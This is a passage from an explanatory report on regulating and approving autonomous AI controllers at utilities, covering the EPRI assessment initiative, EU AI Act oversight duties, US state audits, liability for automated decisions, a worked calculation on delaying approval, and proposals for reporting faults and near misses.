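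An industry project may produce more relevant guidance. EPRI (2026), the electricity industry's research institute, announced SAFERai.power in August and plans to define levels of autonomy and classes of use, provide templates for evidence, and release a free assessment tool. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* lists NERC, several grid operators, Microsoft and NVIDIA among the founding members. Suppliers know their products best, but they have an interest in how demanding the assessment is. A utility could use the planned templates and still set its own thresholds.

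#### The European Union

Annex III of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, classes an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it to be a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Makers of such systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. They generally assess these infrastructure systems themselves, without an outside body.

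Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The article doesn't require a person to approve every action, so a controller that acts within fixed limits could comply. But compliance would be hard if the supervisor had no independent instruments and no time to intervene.

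It is less clear whether the waterworks controller counts as a safety component. The Act as passed in 2024 includes components whose failure endangers people or property, which could cover a controller that can leave a town without water. But an explanatory passage describes safety components in infrastructure as devices that protect it but aren't needed for it to function, such as those that monitor water pressure. A controller that runs the pumps every day fits that description poorly.

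The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. Until then, a European owner who wants these protections has to write them into the purchase contract.

#### State regulators in the US

As of August 2026, no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, according to Mondaq (2026), a site that publishes law firms' analyses. Arizona's commission had opened the only formal examination and expected to hold a workshop in October. It asked electricity, gas and water utilities how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning, which leave more time to catch mistakes than live control does.

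New York followed on 17 September with an audit of AI use by gas, water and electric utilities. Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that the state's regulators were concerned that growing dependence on AI creates new risks for critical infrastructure. An audit can show regulators which systems already have authority over equipment, but it doesn't by itself limit that authority. The waterworks should be able to answer such an audit with a list of functions, the controller's stage for each, and the current safety case.

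### Who answers for an automated decision

If an AI system's decision breaks a NERC standard, the regulator will probably first pursue the company registered to comply with it. Schlottmann, writing for a company that sells compliance services, says in *Integrating AI into Compliance Programs* that AI doesn't change the basic obligations of registered companies. Mondaq's article, however, leaves open whether regulators would penalise an AI-driven violation in the same way as a human one.

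Companies can face substantial penalties even for unintentional violations. When setting penalties, NERC considers a company's compliance history, whether it reported the violation itself, whether it cooperated, and whether it had a compliance programme. It also considers whether managers took part in an intentional violation or tried to conceal one. A company that can show which software version acted, what data it received and who had authorised it is therefore in a better position than one that can only blame its supplier.

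Who pays for the damage is less settled. If an update causes the waterworks controller to leave the pumps off and a hospital loses water, the hospital might sue the town for inadequate testing or oversight. The hospital or the town might sue the supplier over a defective product. Mondaq adds a third possibility, strict liability, under which a court could hold a company liable for letting AI control an abnormally dangerous activity, even without finding that the company was careless. Ordinary insurance may exclude losses that involve AI or computer failures, so the town could win its case and still find nobody able to pay.

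The contract should settle as much of this as possible beforehand, including who pays for retesting after an update and who keeps the records. The safety case should record doubts, even if lawyers worry that these would help the hospital in court. Leaving them out would make the safety case less useful for preventing the accident, and an owner who never looked for them may have difficulty showing reasonable care.

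### Whether stricter approval is worth the delay

Slow approval also causes harm if the new system would have prevented outages. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites an international survey in which 70% of grid operators used AI for asset management and planning but only 23% used it in daily operations such as load forecasting. CSIS wants demonstration projects in priority regions, and sandboxes where regulators let companies try new tools under controlled conditions. Its argument for faster adoption is strongest for forecasting and for calculating how much power a line can carry in the day's weather. Staff can check those results against what happens, so using AI for these tasks doesn't require giving it control.

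Opponents of faster approval doubt that some systems should be in control at all. Dai and colleagues quote the robotics researcher Missy Cummings, who considers generative AI "simply too dangerous to include in safety-critical systems". They accept part of her concern, because such models produce plausible outputs with no built-in guarantee that those outputs are feasible. They propose surrounding the model with hard constraints and worst-case tests, but don't demonstrate this design on a working grid.

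An owner could use a rough calculation to compare the risk of delaying approval with the risk of approving too early. Suppose a town loses its water supply once a year under manual control and would lose it once in ten years with an autonomous controller. Delaying approval for two years then causes 1.8 extra losses. Suppose also that the controller might contain a hidden flaw that would cause a disaster as bad as 50 ordinary losses, and that two more years of testing have an even chance of finding it. The delay is worthwhile if the probability of such a flaw exceeds about 7%.

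The owner could also run a supervised trial instead of approving the controller quickly or waiting two years. If the supervised controller still prevented two-thirds of the avoidable losses over those two years, the losses incurred by holding the trial would fall from 1.8 to 0.6. The trial would then be worthwhile if the probability of a serious flaw exceeded 2.4%. This assumes that supervisors or fixed limits would stop the disaster if the flaw appeared during the trial. They might not stop a fast-moving failure on a power grid, so the trial should begin where mistakes develop slowly and can be reversed, such as at a waterworks with a full tank.

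Mandatory reporting of faults would also help owners learn from each other's sites. A fault that appears on average once in ten years at a single waterworks would first appear after about four months across 30 waterworks with the same controller. Reporting would let the other 29 owners act on that first case.

Current and forthcoming rules require reports of only some incidents involving autonomous controllers. Forthcoming US rules will require power generators to report substantial cyber incidents, including breaches that involve AI, but may not cover a bad decision by a controller that hasn't been breached. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it, but they wouldn't have to report a near miss that an operator catches.

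A more useful reporting scheme would include near misses. Each report would give the software version, the controller's stage of authority, the data it received, what it did, and what prevented harm. Owners would also report how many decisions the controller made, since regulators can't calculate a failure rate from the failures alone. Owners may hesitate to report mistakes that could bring penalties or lawsuits, so regulators could reduce penalties for prompt reports and publish technical findings without naming the site. They could still act against an owner who concealed a failure or ignored a known fault.
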